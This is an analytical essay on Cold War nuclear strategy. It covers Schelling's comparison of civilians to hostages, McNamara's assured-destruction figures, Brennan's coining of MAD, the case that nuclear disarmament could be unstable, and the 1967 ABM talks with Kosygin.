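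By the mid-1960s, both the submarines and the buried missiles looked able to survive an attack and carry out the threat. The willingness to carry it out was harder to guarantee, because a captor who kills his hostages has nothing left to bargain with. If the Soviet Union attacked American missile silos but spared the cities, a president who destroyed Soviet cities in reply would lose his best means of protecting New York and Chicago. Schelling wrote in 1960 that if a war began by mistake, live Russians and unspent weapons would be about the only bargaining assets the United States had. The hostage comparison is therefore an argument for restraint during a war, although critics often took it to mean the automatic destruction of cities.

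The threat was even harder to believe when a government made it on behalf of an ally, a policy strategists call extended deterrence. Herman Kahn, Brennan's colleague at the Hudson Institute, remarked that Kennedy meant it when he called himself a Berliner, but thought people would have laughed at President Johnson if he had called himself a Parisian.

A government could try to rescue its hostages by destroying the enemy's missiles before launch, shooting down the warheads, or moving its people out of the way. Schelling preferred weapons that cannot destroy missiles because a missile accurate enough to destroy a silo would let a government attempt the first.

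The dispute over evacuation shows how uncertain this condition was. According to the 1969 Soviet civil defence manual, early dispersal could cut the loss of life from as much as 90 per cent in an unprotected large city to between 5 and 8 per cent. The physicist Eugene Wigner told the columnist Joseph Alsop in 1971 that the United States held no more than five million Russians as "nuclear hostages". That was about 2 per cent of the Soviet population, and Alsop noted that Stalin had sent four times as many to their deaths. Asked about Wigner's estimate after he had left office, McNamara answered, "If true, it's not enough." Boylan and colleagues took the estimate seriously, but they conceded that evacuation would not save the Soviet economy, and a government could hardly empty its cities without alerting the other side.

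The fourth condition held reasonably well as long as neither side could hope to disarm the other, since neither government had anything to gain by killing the other's civilians unprovoked. Once a disarming strike looked possible, keeping the peace would no longer guarantee safety. The terms were also vague. An ancient ruler knew what he had promised, but Washington and Moscow never agreed on which acts, short of a direct nuclear attack, would break the bargain.

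### Where the comparison fails

Schelling's despots sent their hostages to live at a foreign court, but Soviet and American civilians stayed at home, so each government kept custody of its enemy's hostages. It could build shelters for them at any time, and its enemy would have to wonder why. The hostages also didn't grow up among the other side's people, which was how Schelling imagined affection might begin.

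The civilians did not consent to being hostages. A king's son probably had little say either, but the king was at least risking his own child to guarantee his own promise, while nuclear leaders risked everyone's children. An ancient hostage might also go home when the contract ended, but civilians remain hostages for as long as the weapons exist.

People in countries outside the bargain were also exposed, because fallout crosses borders and a neutral government could not make Washington or Moscow keep its word. A Project Syndicate commentary, written while the 1972 treaty was still in force, counted the citizens of "other countries" among the permanent hostages.

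The most serious difference is how much harm an accident could do even if neither side had broken the terms. A guard at an ancient court might have killed a prince by mistake, but a nuclear accident could kill a hundred million people and set off the same slaughter in the other country. To reduce this danger, Schelling suggested stationing Russians at strategic points around the United States, with authentic channels to Moscow, so that they could report at once that nothing was happening if Soviet warning systems gave a false alarm. They would have served the same purpose as the spies the despots exchanged. Such arrangements might make an accident less likely in any given year, but the hostages would still be at risk every year.

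### How much destruction was enough

The comparison explains why a government might want to keep the other side's cities exposed, but not how many weapons that takes. McNamara had to give a number because he had a budget to defend. In a June 1962 speech at Ann Arbor, Michigan, he said the main targets in a nuclear war should be enemy forces rather than civilians. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* (2001), the air force's bomber and missile command then asked for some 10,000 Minuteman missiles. William Kaufmann, one of McNamara's advisers, remembered him repeatedly asking what the upper limit was.

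McNamara found a ceiling in "assured destruction", the ability to absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker as a functioning society. He set out the reasoning for President Johnson in December 1964, in a memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*. He admitted that nobody could say precisely how much destruction deterrence required. It seemed reasonable to assume, he wrote, that killing a quarter of the Soviet population and destroying more than two-thirds of its industry would be intolerable to any industrialised nation. The memorandum included these estimates for a Soviet population of 240 million:

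| One-megaton warheads delivered | Soviet deaths, with existing shelters | Soviet deaths, with nationwide fallout shelters | Industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 million | 17 million | 50% |
| 200 | 46 million | 32 million | 65% |
| 400 | 68 million | 51 million | 74% |
| 800 | 94 million | 74 million | 77% |

Four hundred warheads would kill 28 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy 74 per cent of industry, slightly more than McNamara's standard. Doubling the attack would add 11 percentage points to the share of people killed but only 3 to the share of industry destroyed, because the additional warheads would fall on smaller and smaller cities. Warheads beyond about 850 would hit towns of fewer than 20,000 people. The standard was therefore close to the point where more warheads would add little damage. That point depended on how the population was spread among cities,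 not on what Soviet leaders would have found unbearable.

The official figures also changed. By January 1968 McNamara was speaking of a fifth to a quarter of the population. Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who had worked in his Systems Analysis Office, later gave the standard for industry as 50 per cent. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on their book, they described the figures as a "judgment" by McNamara that the president, Congress and apparently the public had accepted. Their own damage estimates were higher than those of 1964. They estimated that 200 warheads, half the earlier number, would kill 21 per cent of the population and destroy 72 per cent of industry, which would be enough to meet the revised standard. Kaufmann was franker in 1996, calling assured destruction a "white lie" and a device "to try to fend off the Air Force, primarily".

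The missiles that the government had already authorised far exceeded the requirement. McNamara calculated in 1964 that, in the early 1970s, these missiles alone could kill 105 million people even after a Soviet first strike. He used this result to argue against a new bomber costing $9 billion or more. Assured destruction was thus mainly a reason for refusing weapons. Ted Greenwood and Michael Nacht made a similar point in a *Foreign Affairs* article that Muskie (1974) reprinted in the Congressional Record, in *Counterforce Strategy*. They wrote that McNamara's staff had used the criterion to decide the size of the force, and had never required a massive attack on cities in reply to every nuclear strike.

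The standard specified only what the United States must be able to do to the Soviet Union. It became mutual because McNamara assumed that Soviet planners wanted the same ability. In the 1964 memorandum, he observed that limiting damage to America was the same problem as Soviet assured destruction, viewed from the other side. Each American protected by a defence was one fewer hostage for the Soviet Union, and he thought it could put as many Americans back at risk by adding missiles, for substantially less than the defence had cost.

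He nevertheless gave fallout shelters the highest priority among measures to limit damage. In one projected attack on American cities and military targets, a $5.2 billion shelter programme would have reduced deaths from 163 million to 120 million, at about $120 for each life saved. Two years later, in his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, he rejected any attempt to keep American deaths very low in the heaviest Soviet attack, writing that it would be very expensive and was probably infeasible.

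### Brennan's attack

Brennan, who had edited the *Daedalus* issue in which Schelling drew his comparison, became the best-known opponent of this reasoning. In *Foreign Affairs* in April 1969, he cited McNamara's own estimate that certain wars of the mid-1970s would kill 120 million Americans. Missile defences costing $10 billion to $20 billion might reduce that to between 10 and 40 million. Without defences, the country would lose more than half its people and might never recover. In the best case with defences, perhaps 90 per cent would survive, and the economy might recover within five to ten years.

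He added a political and a moral objection in the journal *Orbis* in 1971. Americans had not created a Department of Defense, he wrote, "for the purpose of deliberately making us all hostages to enemy weapons". He asked readers to imagine each superpower letting the other plant nuclear mines under its major cities. The arrangement would resemble assured destruction in many ways, and he was sure most citizens would revolt at it. He also thought it wrong to create a permanent system that would intentionally exterminate millions of innocent people if it failed. If the country had to accept such a system for a time, it should be "seeking ways out of it, not ways to enshrine it".

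Brennan's most effective criticism was the acronym MAD, which he made by putting "mutual" in front of McNamara's phrase "assured destruction". The date is uncertain. Some accounts give 1962, which is hard to believe because McNamara was then still promoting attacks on military targets and had not yet adopted assured destruction. Air & Space Forces Magazine traces the acronym to a *New York Times* article of 1969, but that account was published 32 years later. The two reports that Brennan wrote with Boylan and Kahn in March 1972 still use the abbreviation "AD". Other critics were using the full phrase by the end of that year, and in early 1974 Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* credited the acronym to Brennan. The insult soon became the ordinary name for the policy. At a US congressional hearing in the mid-1970s, a speaker referred without irony to the country's "declared nuclear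 policy of mutual assured destruction".

Brennan's arithmetic holds the Soviet attack constant, which is its weak point. McNamara's analysts expected the Soviet Union to respond to an American defence, and they concluded that deaths would be very high whether the United States defended 52 cities, 25 or none. Brennan and his co-authors replied that Moscow might build its own defences instead of more missiles, since it had not greatly improved its bombers when the Americans strengthened their air defences in the 1950s. But the Soviet Union had built long-range missiles, which made those air defences largely useless, as McNamara had pointed out in 1964.

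Brennan's proposal would also have left much of the hostage relationship in place. Ten to forty million Americans would still have been at risk, and he wanted the United States to remain able to do "at least as badly unto the Soviets" as they could do to it. His moral objection therefore applies to his own position too, though with fewer lives at stake.

Supporters of assured destruction had no good answer to that objection. Boylan, Brennan and Kahn (1972) write in their companion report, *Alternatives to Assured Destruction*, that supporters held in essence that no attack would ever occur, so the question of killing innocent Russians would never arise. This summary comes from opponents, but anyone who relies on that reply needs a certainty about deterrence that nobody has.

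### A condition or a policy

In 1973 the strategist Fred Iklé wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that deterrence by assured destruction rested on "the mass killing of hostages", a form of warfare he said had been condemned since the Dark Ages. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who directed the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, replied that the search for an alternative was futile because neither technology nor strategy could change the mutual hostage relationship. The Atlas Society's *The Moral Necessity of Missile Defense* later quoted Iklé's words with approval.

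He developed the point with Spurgeon Keeny, a former deputy director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, in their 1981/82 article *Nuclear weapons in the 1980s*, best known by its subtitle, "MAD versus NUTS". NUTS, short for "nuclear utilization target selection", was their name for plans to fight a nuclear war by striking selected targets. They argued that mutual assured destruction (MAD) was a condition no policy could change, because the stockpiles could cause massive devastation, no defence could prevent it, and nobody could be sure of controlling a nuclear war once it began. They also argued that NUTS proposals might increase the danger.

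This is a good answer to the charge that officials had chosen to make Americans hostages. Brennan's imaginary mines are so repellent because a government could simply refuse to let the enemy plant them, whereas it could not stop the Soviet Union from owning missiles. The comparison with the mines fails if no workable defence existed, because citizens were then hostages whatever their government thought.

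But vulnerability comes in degrees. McNamara's estimates for shelters suggest that a country can save more than 40 million people and still be open to destruction, so vulnerability alone does not determine how much protection to provide. It also does not determine where to aim. Russell Dougherty, a former head of the US Strategic Air Command, insisted that "we never targeted cities", though attacks on military targets would still have killed tens of millions of Soviet civilians. *US Nuclear Deterrence Policy and Its Problems*, from the Berlin research institute SWP, doubts that careful aim resolves the moral problem. It objects that proponents of such targeting describe nuclear weapons as usable in a tolerable way while relying on the fear of uncontrollable escalation for deterrence.

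Preserving mutual vulnerability was also a policy. Scientific American's *Limited Nuclear War* did not distinguish the policy from the fact when it described American strategy as resting on the "recognition and acceptance" of the fact that Americans and Russians were each other's nuclear hostages. Recognising that fact required no treaty, but the 1972 ban on nationwide missile defence committed both governments to preserving it. There is a respectable case for the ban even if defences would fail, since trying to build them could provoke the other side into adding missiles and make it fear a first strike. The claim that vulnerability is inescapable does not establish that case. The National Institute for Public Policy (2022), an American research group, was still attacking "mutual vulnerability as policy".

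Keeny and Panofsky's claim is strongest when applied to what one government can do alone. McNamara was pessimistic about defence because the Soviet Union could cheaply outbuild it, but an agreement could in principle have limited that ability. Brennan wanted the two powers to restrict offensive missiles tightly and allow defences to grow. He thought this more practical than deep cuts alone, which would require more inspection than Moscow was likely to accept. With a strong defence in place, a few hidden missiles would matter less. Jerome Wiesner, who had introduced the *Daedalus* issue and opposed missile defence, conceded in 1969 that defences might be a good thing if both sides froze their offensive forces. He did not believe the freeze would last, because people would soon argue that better defences called for more missiles to preserve deterrence. Boylan and colleagues answered that nobody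 had tried such an arrangement.

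## The argument that disarmament would itself be unstable

The obvious way to release the hostages is to abolish the weapons that threaten them. Schelling conceded in 1960 that, compared with a peaceful disarmed world, schemes to stabilise mutual deterrence were "a poor second best". He preferred them because he doubted that a disarmed world would stay peaceful or stay disarmed, and he was still making the case in 2009. The argument has four steps:

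1. People will still know how to build nuclear weapons after they have destroyed them.
2. As declared stocks shrink, a hidden stock of any given size brings a larger advantage.
3. In a serious crisis at zero, each government would fear that the other was about to rearm, or already had, and would hurry to rearm first.
4. A disarmed world might therefore be more prone to war, including nuclear war, than one in which both sides have forces that can survive an attack.

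The last step compares two dangerous worlds, so it is possible to accept the other three and still think disarmament the safer choice.

Schelling gave the argument only a couple of paragraphs in 1960. He wrote that total disarmament would not rule out a later arms race, and that a race starting from a low level might be more violent because an advantage is easier to gain when neither side has much. His evidence was Sputnik. He thought Americans had been complacent about it because they already had so many weapons that no single Soviet achievement could upset the balance, whereas a nearly unarmed America would have had more to fear. Complacency does not describe the mood in Washington in late 1957 well, but his point about small forces does not depend on it.

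Schelling also suspected disarmers of a double standard. Wiesner, in his foreword to the same issue of Daedalus, wrote that wars had occurred "with distressing regularity", and that history gave every reason to expect another major one if the powers did not change course. Schelling had in mind people who went further and said that nations cannot live with arms without using them. Even if they were right, he replied, it might take more skill and wisdom to disarm completely than to own weapons without using them. Institutions strong enough to disarm the world and prevent arms races for ever might also be strong enough to keep an armed world at peace. This is a fair reply to anyone who is pessimistic about deterrence but optimistic about disarmament. But Schelling did not show that the two tasks need the same institutions, or that failure would do as much harm in one case as in the other.

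### Knowledge and the decision to use it

Nobody seriously disputes that the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons would survive disarmament. Schelling wrote in the 1960s that nothing short of universal brain surgery could erase it. His critics deny that much follows from this. An article on Common Dreams attacks what it calls the myth of disinvention, pointing out that nobody disinvented the penny-farthing bicycle or the Stanley Steamer, and that people simply stopped making them. The comparison is weak. Nobody gains by reviving obsolete machines, and no government fears that an enemy is secretly building them, whereas the last country to keep a nuclear weapon might gain a great deal.

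Countries that could build the bomb but have not are better evidence. *Reaching Zero*, in The Nation, says Japan could have one quickly if it chose, and cites a State Department estimate that some fifty other countries could also build one. Those that go without can only be doing so for political reasons. South Africa went further by destroying the six bombs it had secretly built. It did so as apartheid was ending, and told the world in 1993. A reader argues in a letter to Physics Today that South Africa gave them up because its troubles with its neighbours and its own people had greatly diminished, and that a country's motives matter more than its access to knowledge.

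These cases show that a government can know how to build a bomb and choose not to have one. They are weaker evidence about a world in which every government makes that choice. Japan and many other countries that could build a bomb rely on an American promise to retaliate on their behalf, and that promise could no longer include nuclear retaliation if every country gave up its nuclear weapons. South Africa also had no nuclear-armed rival that might have secretly kept a few bombs.

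### Twenty hidden warheads

Suppose a country agrees to cut its arsenal but hides 20 warheads. The hidden warheads add only 1 per cent to its arsenal if both sides keep 2,000, but they give it a nuclear monopoly if both sides declare zero.

The same 20 warheads matter much more when arsenals are small because of their effect on a first strike. In this example, as before, each missile sits in a silo and carries one warhead, and a warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying the silo it attacks. The attacker fires all his missiles.

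| Declared warheads on each side | Hidden stock as a share of the declared arsenal | Victim's surviving missiles if the attacker hid nothing | Victim's surviving missiles if the attacker hid 20 warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1% | 400 | 397 |
| 200 | 10% | 40 | 37 |
| 20 | 100% | 4 | 1 |
| 0 | Monopoly | None to begin with | None to begin with |

A cheat's undeclared warheads destroy about three more missiles whatever the size of the declared arsenals. Losing three missiles out of 400 makes no difference to the victim's ability to retaliate, but losing three out of four removes most of it. With 20 declared warheads on each side, the undeclared warheads raise the chance that an attack leaves the victim with nothing from about 1 per cent to 44 per cent, and at zero the cheat does not have to destroy anything because the victim has no missiles.

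The figures depend on the weapons being in silos. If each side kept its last 20 warheads on submarines that the other could not find, neither could disarm the other with a first strike, and the two countries could deter each other at 20 as they had at 2,000. Deep cuts are therefore not necessarily destabilising. Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, welcomed the prospect of substantial American and Russian reductions. Miles (2018), in *Facing the central questions of nuclear disarmament*, was more worried. The two countries had already cut their arsenals by about 85 per cent, and he expected further cuts to make finding and attacking hidden weapons more valuable. Missile defences that could not stop a large attack might also stop a small one, especially if a first strike had already reduced its size.

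Inspectors would have to determine whether anyone had hidden 20 warheads, or the material for them, but the great powers had given up on a complete audit of fissionable material by 1955. Schelling observed that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator, or could escape radiation detectors if it were put at the bottom of a well. He thought that only the fear of a whistle-blower made success in hiding it at all doubtful. He also expected a "responsible" government to keep some material back in case of war, and to assume that other responsible governments were doing the same. Even a government with no aggressive plans might therefore cheat as a precaution.

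Philip Noel-Baker, a British Labour politician who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1959, was the most persistent defender of inspection. In *The Arms Race* (1958), he argued that thorough control was feasible and that evasion was much less dangerous than letting the arms race continue. His programme covered aircraft, missiles and conventional forces as well as bombs. This breadth makes cheating harder, because hidden warheads need a means of delivery, crews and a chain of command, and each additional person who knows about them might expose them. It is less of an obstacle to a government that needs to deliver only a few bombs and could use airliners or merchant ships.

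Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, a reply to Schelling, maintained that only the United States and Russia could conceivably hide enough material to stay close to having a weapon, and that Schelling was wrong to credit every major power with this ability. If Bollfrass was right, inspectors would have two hard cases instead of a dozen. But those two countries have the longest nuclear rivalry, and each would know that the other could hide material. Noel-Baker made a good case that inspection could make cheating risky, but neither he nor Bollfrass could promise that inspectors would find the last 20 warheads, which would matter most once all the others were gone.

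### The race to rebuild

In *The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in 1962, Schelling argued that deterrence would not disappear along with the weapons. Countries could still fight and rearm, so peace in a crisis would depend on whether any of them could gain by starting first, the same test he applied to missiles and bombers. *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, an essay in *Dissent*, criticized his later works for treating general and complete disarmament with disdain, but in the 1962 essay he took the idea seriously enough to ask how it would work.

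He returned to the subject in his book *Arms and Influence* (1966), long extracts from which appear in Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation* (2026). He wrote that the United States was close to total disarmament, by the standards of 1944, when the Second World War began. Virtually none of the munitions its forces later used existed in September 1939, which delayed American participation but did not prevent it. If a war that could turn nuclear began from similar disarmament, the side that expected to produce the first few dozen megatons would expect to dominate the other, whether production took days or months. Each side's nuclear plants would decide the war, as the king decides a game of chess. Commandos, saboteurs or ordinary explosives might be enough to destroy the plants, so the war could begin before anyone had a nuclear bomb.

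By 2009 Henry Kissinger, George Shultz, William Perry and Sam Nunn had endorsed nuclear abolition in the *Wall Street Journal*, and President Obama had adopted it as a goal in a speech in Prague. Schelling complained that hardly anyone was asking why a world without nuclear weapons should be safer than a world with some. He proposed that "having the bomb" means having a schedule of how many weapons a government could produce and how soon. He compared this to Switzerland, which he said does not really have an army but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. The United States took about five years to build its first two bombs, whereas India might now need a few weeks or less. On this view, countries in a world without nuclear weapons would still be able to build them very quickly.

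Schelling then imagined what the winner of a race to rebuild might do in self-defence. It might bomb the other side's nuclear plants while it built more weapons and demanded surrender. It might threaten a nuclear attack unless its rival admitted inspectors, or saboteurs, to search out every laboratory and cache. It might try to kill the enemy leadership. The most hopeful possibility was a crash "rearmament agreement", under which both sides would build small deterrent forces and the inspectors who had been verifying disarmament would verify those forces instead. Otherwise he expected "a nervous world" in which the United States, Russia, China, Israel and perhaps a dozen others would have hair-trigger mobilisation plans, with drills and lists of targets.

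Miles thought the incentive to rearm would be much stronger than the incentive to build nuclear weapons had been in the 1940s. Few people then understood what such weapons could do, yet Germany sought them and the United States built and used them.

Bollfrass objected that Schelling overrated the first few bombs. He drew on work by Ward Wilson to argue that nuclear weapons are good at destroying cities, but that destroying cities has never won a war. Sherman burned Atlanta and Union troops took Richmond, but the American Civil War ended only when the Confederate armies were surrounded and facing defeat. This objection does not fully answer Schelling's argument, because the government that rearmed first would aim at its rival's nuclear plants, which are a much smaller target than an army.

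The historical record gives the objection more support. Common Dreams' *A Powerful Peace* (2008) points out that the Soviet Union lost in Afghanistan, and the United States in Vietnam, without getting any use from their nuclear arsenals. Schelling listed both wars, among about eight that nuclear powers had fought against opponents without the bomb, to show how strong the taboo on using it had become. In the same essay he asked whether a government would lose a war without resorting to nuclear weapons, and two of his own examples show that governments have. The United States also had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949, yet it neither attacked Soviet nuclear plants nor stopped Stalin from blockading Berlin.

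Neither Vietnam nor Afghanistan threatened the survival of the stronger power, and in 1949 American intelligence was surprised by how soon the Soviet Union had the bomb. A government that saw a mortal enemy weeks away from a weapon would be under much greater pressure to preempt. The evidence therefore suggests that preemption is a serious possibility, but Schelling wrote as if it were certain when he claimed that "the urge to preempt would dominate".

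### Could the ability to rebuild deter?

In *The Abolition* (1984), Jonathan Schell, a writer for the *New Yorker*, accepted the first step of the argument, that the knowledge was permanent, and proposed to base a disarmed world on it. Countries would destroy their weapons but remain able to build new ones within weeks, so an aggressor would have to expect delayed nuclear retaliation. In Schell's phrase, "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation". He would also have allowed defensive forces, partly to protect against a small hidden stock. Schelling granted in 2009 that deterrence might take this form, with each former nuclear power making it known that it would respond promptly to any rearmament.

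Suppose country A secretly starts to rebuild and country B notices after *d* days. If A needs *a* days to produce usable weapons and B needs *b* days, A will have a monopoly for *d* + *b* − *a* days. If B notices after 10 days, A's monopoly lasts 10 days whether both countries need 60 days to rebuild or only five. Slow rebuilding does not by itself shorten the monopoly, but in the first case there are 50 days between the discovery and A's first weapon, while in the second A has weapons before B notices. If A needs 60 days and B needs only 40, B finishes first and A has no reason to start. But a government that has hidden finished warheads needs no time to rebuild, so its monopoly lasts for as long as the other side takes to notice and rebuild.

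Disarmament would have the advantage of giving governments more time to respond to a warning. With missiles on alert, a president may have minutes to decide whether a radar signal is an attack. Without nuclear weapons there would be nothing to launch, so a false alarm could at worst start a building programme, which a government can stop. Schelling's own account of 1914 is the best reason to doubt that governments would use the time well. Mobilising the armies of Europe took days, but the steps that prepared a country for war were also the steps that would begin one, and stopping halfway would have left its army in confusion. Building a bomb would be easier to pause than mobilising an army, and both sides could halt their work under inspection, although whichever side was ahead would have to be persuaded to stop.

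The factories must also survive. If everyone knows where they are, the first few bombs or a squad of commandos can destroy them, and they deter no better than the unprotected bombers that worried Wohlstetter. Dispersing them and keeping their locations secret would protect them, but inspectors could not then tell a permitted reserve from preparations to cheat. Schell's plan therefore needs plants that inspectors can watch and an enemy cannot destroy, which would be difficult to achieve.

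Lodgaard (2009), in *Toward a nuclear-weapons-free world*, favoured abolition but rejected keeping a reserve capacity to rebuild weapons. He argued that governments that suspected one another would try to shorten their own rebuilding times, and more countries would join them. The reserve's staff would cite threats to justify their work, ask for more resources and quite possibly prefer real weapons to potential ones. If a country rearmed, a first strike would also be more tempting than it is among today's arsenals. He wanted to go "below zero" by eliminating the material set aside for weapons, dismantling weapons plants and finding other work for their staff. He admitted that civilian plutonium would remain a problem, so "below zero" is a matter of degree.

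### What zero would require

A disarmed world could have more crises than an armed one without being more dangerous. Miles warned that abolishing nuclear weapons could raise the risk of nuclear war more than any other step a government might take. One reader replied beneath the article that a country that builds a bomb during a war and uses it would do terrible damage, but far less than an exchange between powers with thousands of missiles on alert. In McNamara's 1964 estimates, an attack with 800 warheads killed almost four times as many people as one with 100. If a war after hasty rearmament resembled the smaller attack and a war between fully armed powers resembled the larger one, nuclear war would have to be almost four times as likely in a disarmed world to cause the same expected harm.

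A comparison of a nuclear-armed world with a disarmed one should also include conventional war. Schelling pointed out that major wars had always broken out before nuclear weapons existed. If the weapons did prevent a third world war, abolishing them could lead to tens of millions of deaths even if no nuclear weapon were used. Bollfrass, citing Zbigniew Brzezinski, denied that nuclear weapons were needed to explain the long peace between Washington and Moscow. Nobody can rerun the Cold War without nuclear weapons, so this comparison relies on judgement far more than the rest of the argument does.

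Bollfrass also pointed out that the two powers would never reach zero without better relations and a more stable security system in Europe. On this view, Schelling had assumed today's hostility would persist in a world that could exist only after it had eased. This good objection turns Schelling's charge of a double standard against him, but improved relations can also deteriorate. The arrangements would have to survive the next quarrel, and Schelling wondered what would happen if a political party somewhere campaigned to abandon the treaty.

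Hedley Bull treated disarmament as a problem of international order. He argued that it could never be complete, because people would keep the capacity for organised violence and could rebuild what they had given up. States also use armed force, or the threat of it, to resist a neighbour that has become too powerful and to uphold rules that no court can enforce. A disarmed world would need another way of doing these things, which removing the weapons would not provide. The disarmament clause of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly links nuclear disarmament to general and complete disarmament under strict and effective international control. Miles concluded from this that states must first remove the reasons for war, a condition that is very hard to meet. Bull's argument requires only some means of keeping order, which is less than an end to all serious conflict.

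The usual candidate for enforcing disarmament was an international force, which the McCloy–Zorin principles had included. Schelling thought its supporters underestimated what they were asking for, because a force stronger than any combination of countries would be a world government. He wrote that calling it disarmament was like calling the American constitution "a Treaty for Uniform Currency and Interstate Commerce". Its hardest task would be to stop a major country from rearming. A threat to answer the first signs of rearmament with a nuclear attack would be very hard to believe, and an invasion would be a major war. If the force were powerful enough to prevent rearmament, some of its subjects would start plotting against it. Bollfrass wanted a swift conventional response that did not depend on the existing UN Security Council, but he did not say who would carry it out against Russia or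 the United States.

Knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons is permanent, and a small hidden stockpile matters more when other states have few weapons or none. But a race to rebuild is a danger rather than a certainty, and how great a danger depends on inspection, how long rebuilding takes and whether anyone can enforce the agreement. The argument therefore counts heavily against a treaty that would destroy the weapons before settling these matters, but it does not show that complete nuclear disarmament is impossible. Schelling said he hoped there were favourable answers to his questions and was unsure who was working on them.

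Lodgaard's plan comes closest to meeting it. He thought about 30 weapons on each side would be too few to be safe, because an attacker might hope to destroy some, intercept others and see the rest malfunction. He therefore wanted the nuclear powers to stop in the low hundreds while they eliminated the plants and the spare material, and only then give up the remaining weapons in a single step. By then they would also need to cooperate closely enough to enforce the result. Until that last step, each side's cities would remain exposed to the other's retaliation.

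## The ABM Treaty of 1972 and the limits on defence

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system uses radars and interceptors to destroy incoming long-range missiles or their warheads. Most of the arms controllers opposed defending cities this way because they feared that a defence far too weak to stop a first strike might still stop the smaller retaliation that followed. The 1972 treaty restricting such defences came closer than any other agreement to turning their theory into law. Brennan disagreed with them, and thought an ABM system was the least objectionable weapon a government could buy, since it harms only attackers.

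Suppose a country has 100 interceptors, each with an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target. If an enemy strikes first with 1,000 warheads, the interceptors destroy about 80, and the remaining 920 or so ruin the country almost as thoroughly as if it had no defence.

Now suppose the same country strikes first and leaves its victim with 40 warheads, as in the earlier example of ten-warhead missiles in silos. It has enough interceptors to fire two at each warhead. A warhead gets past both with probability 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, so on average 1.6 of the 40 reach their targets, and there is about one chance in five that none do. Without interceptors, the attacker could have lost 40 cities. If both countries have such a defence, each gains more by striking first, and each knows that the other does too.

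The defence also gives the other side a reason to build more missiles. A government that wants to land 40 warheads in retaliation must now have about 120 left after a first strike, because the interceptors will destroy about 80. If only 4 per cent of its warheads survive the strike, it needs an arsenal of 3,000 instead of 1,000. With the larger arsenal, its retaliation would be as deadly as before, but a first strike of its own would be far worse.

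Interceptors around missile silos reduce the incentive to strike first, so they pass Schelling's test, unlike interceptors around cities. In the earlier example, an attacker aimed 200 warheads at 100 silos and left about four missiles intact. If the victim uses 100 interceptors to protect 50 of the silos, firing one at each warhead aimed at them, a warhead's chance of destroying a protected silo falls from 0.8 to 0.16. About 37 missiles then survive. The attacker can send more warheads, but he uses up more of his force to do the same damage.

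### Kosygin's objection

The United States had been working on missile defence since 1955. McNamara told President Johnson that it had spent about $4 billion on the research and another $1.2 billion on devices to help its own missiles get past Soviet defences. He was confident that these devices could counter any defence the Soviet Union was likely to build, and he expected Moscow to respond to American defences in the same way.

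*POTUS ABM Mtg JAN 1967*, a transcript of Johnson's meeting with his scientific advisers, records their view that ABM deployment by both sides would cause more casualties in a nuclear war, because each would build more missiles than it needed to overcome the other's defences. They also saw no need for a defence against China. They thought that forty ten-megaton weapons, which 4 per cent of the B-52 bombers could carry, might cause 150 to 200 million Chinese casualties.

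Johnson still had to answer the supporters of missile defence in Congress. According to the Office of the Historian, a system that protected only 25 cities would be politically indefensible, and a "thin" one would please nobody. Spurgeon Keeny, an arms control official, predicted that opponents would see a thin system as "a foot in the door". An agreement with Moscow would allow Johnson to forgo the system without appearing weak.

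In February 1967, the British foreign secretary, George Brown, met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in London and asked him for an understanding to halt ABM deployment. The State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967) describes the conversation, using notes that a British diplomat let an American official take from the record. Kosygin objected to the American argument that offensive weapons were cheaper, and asked what kind of philosophy concerned itself with "killing people in the cheapest possible way". He said that nuclear war would be neutralised if all countries perfected their defences, whereas scrapping defences would move the money into offensive weapons. He preferred to abolish nuclear weapons altogether.

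Johnson and McNamara tried again when they met Kosygin at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June. According to *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*, McNamara urged limits on both offensive and defensive weapons at lunch on 23 June. Kosygin replied that he would agree if the Americans considered the whole arms race, and later said he was still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* shows him still refusing to discuss "defensive systems only" on 25 June, and Johnson again assuring him that the proposal covered both. Johnson kept asking when and where negotiators could meet, but Kosygin wanted to settle Vietnam and the Middle East first.

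The Atlas Society reports Kosygin's answer at Glassboro as "Defense is moral. Offense is immoral." Read's summary does not contain these words, though they fairly condense what Kosygin had said in London. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) describes the Soviet leaders as baffled, and suggests that Communist Party leaders had probably never heard a detailed account of how defence affects offence. This is doubtful in Kosygin's case, because he had told the British that he fully understood how one side's defences stimulate the other to build more missiles. The setting did not help. In a later conversation preserved by the National Security Archive, a Soviet diplomat said that Johnson should have had McNamara speak to Kosygin privately instead of in front of so many people, and indicated that the Soviet government had debated the question at length.

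Kosygin had found a real weakness in the American case. McNamara assumed that each government would restore its ability to kill the other's citizens, but governments choose whether to do that. Kosygin's alternative, however, would be hard to reach. Two perfect defences would make nuclear missiles useless, but each country would first have only a partial defence, which helps an attacker much more than a victim.

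### Sentinel and Safeguard

McNamara put his argument to the public in San Francisco on 18 September 1967. He said that the American forces on alert alone carried more than 2,200 weapons, over five times as many as assured destruction required (McNamara 1967, *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara*). In the passages on ABM, which appear in the University of Toronto's *U.S. Department of Defense Press Release*, he warned that if the United States built a heavy defence, the Soviet Union would have a strong motive to enlarge its offensive forces enough to cancel the advantage. He called this the "action-reaction phenomenon". He nevertheless announced that the United States would build a light ABM system to protect itself against China.

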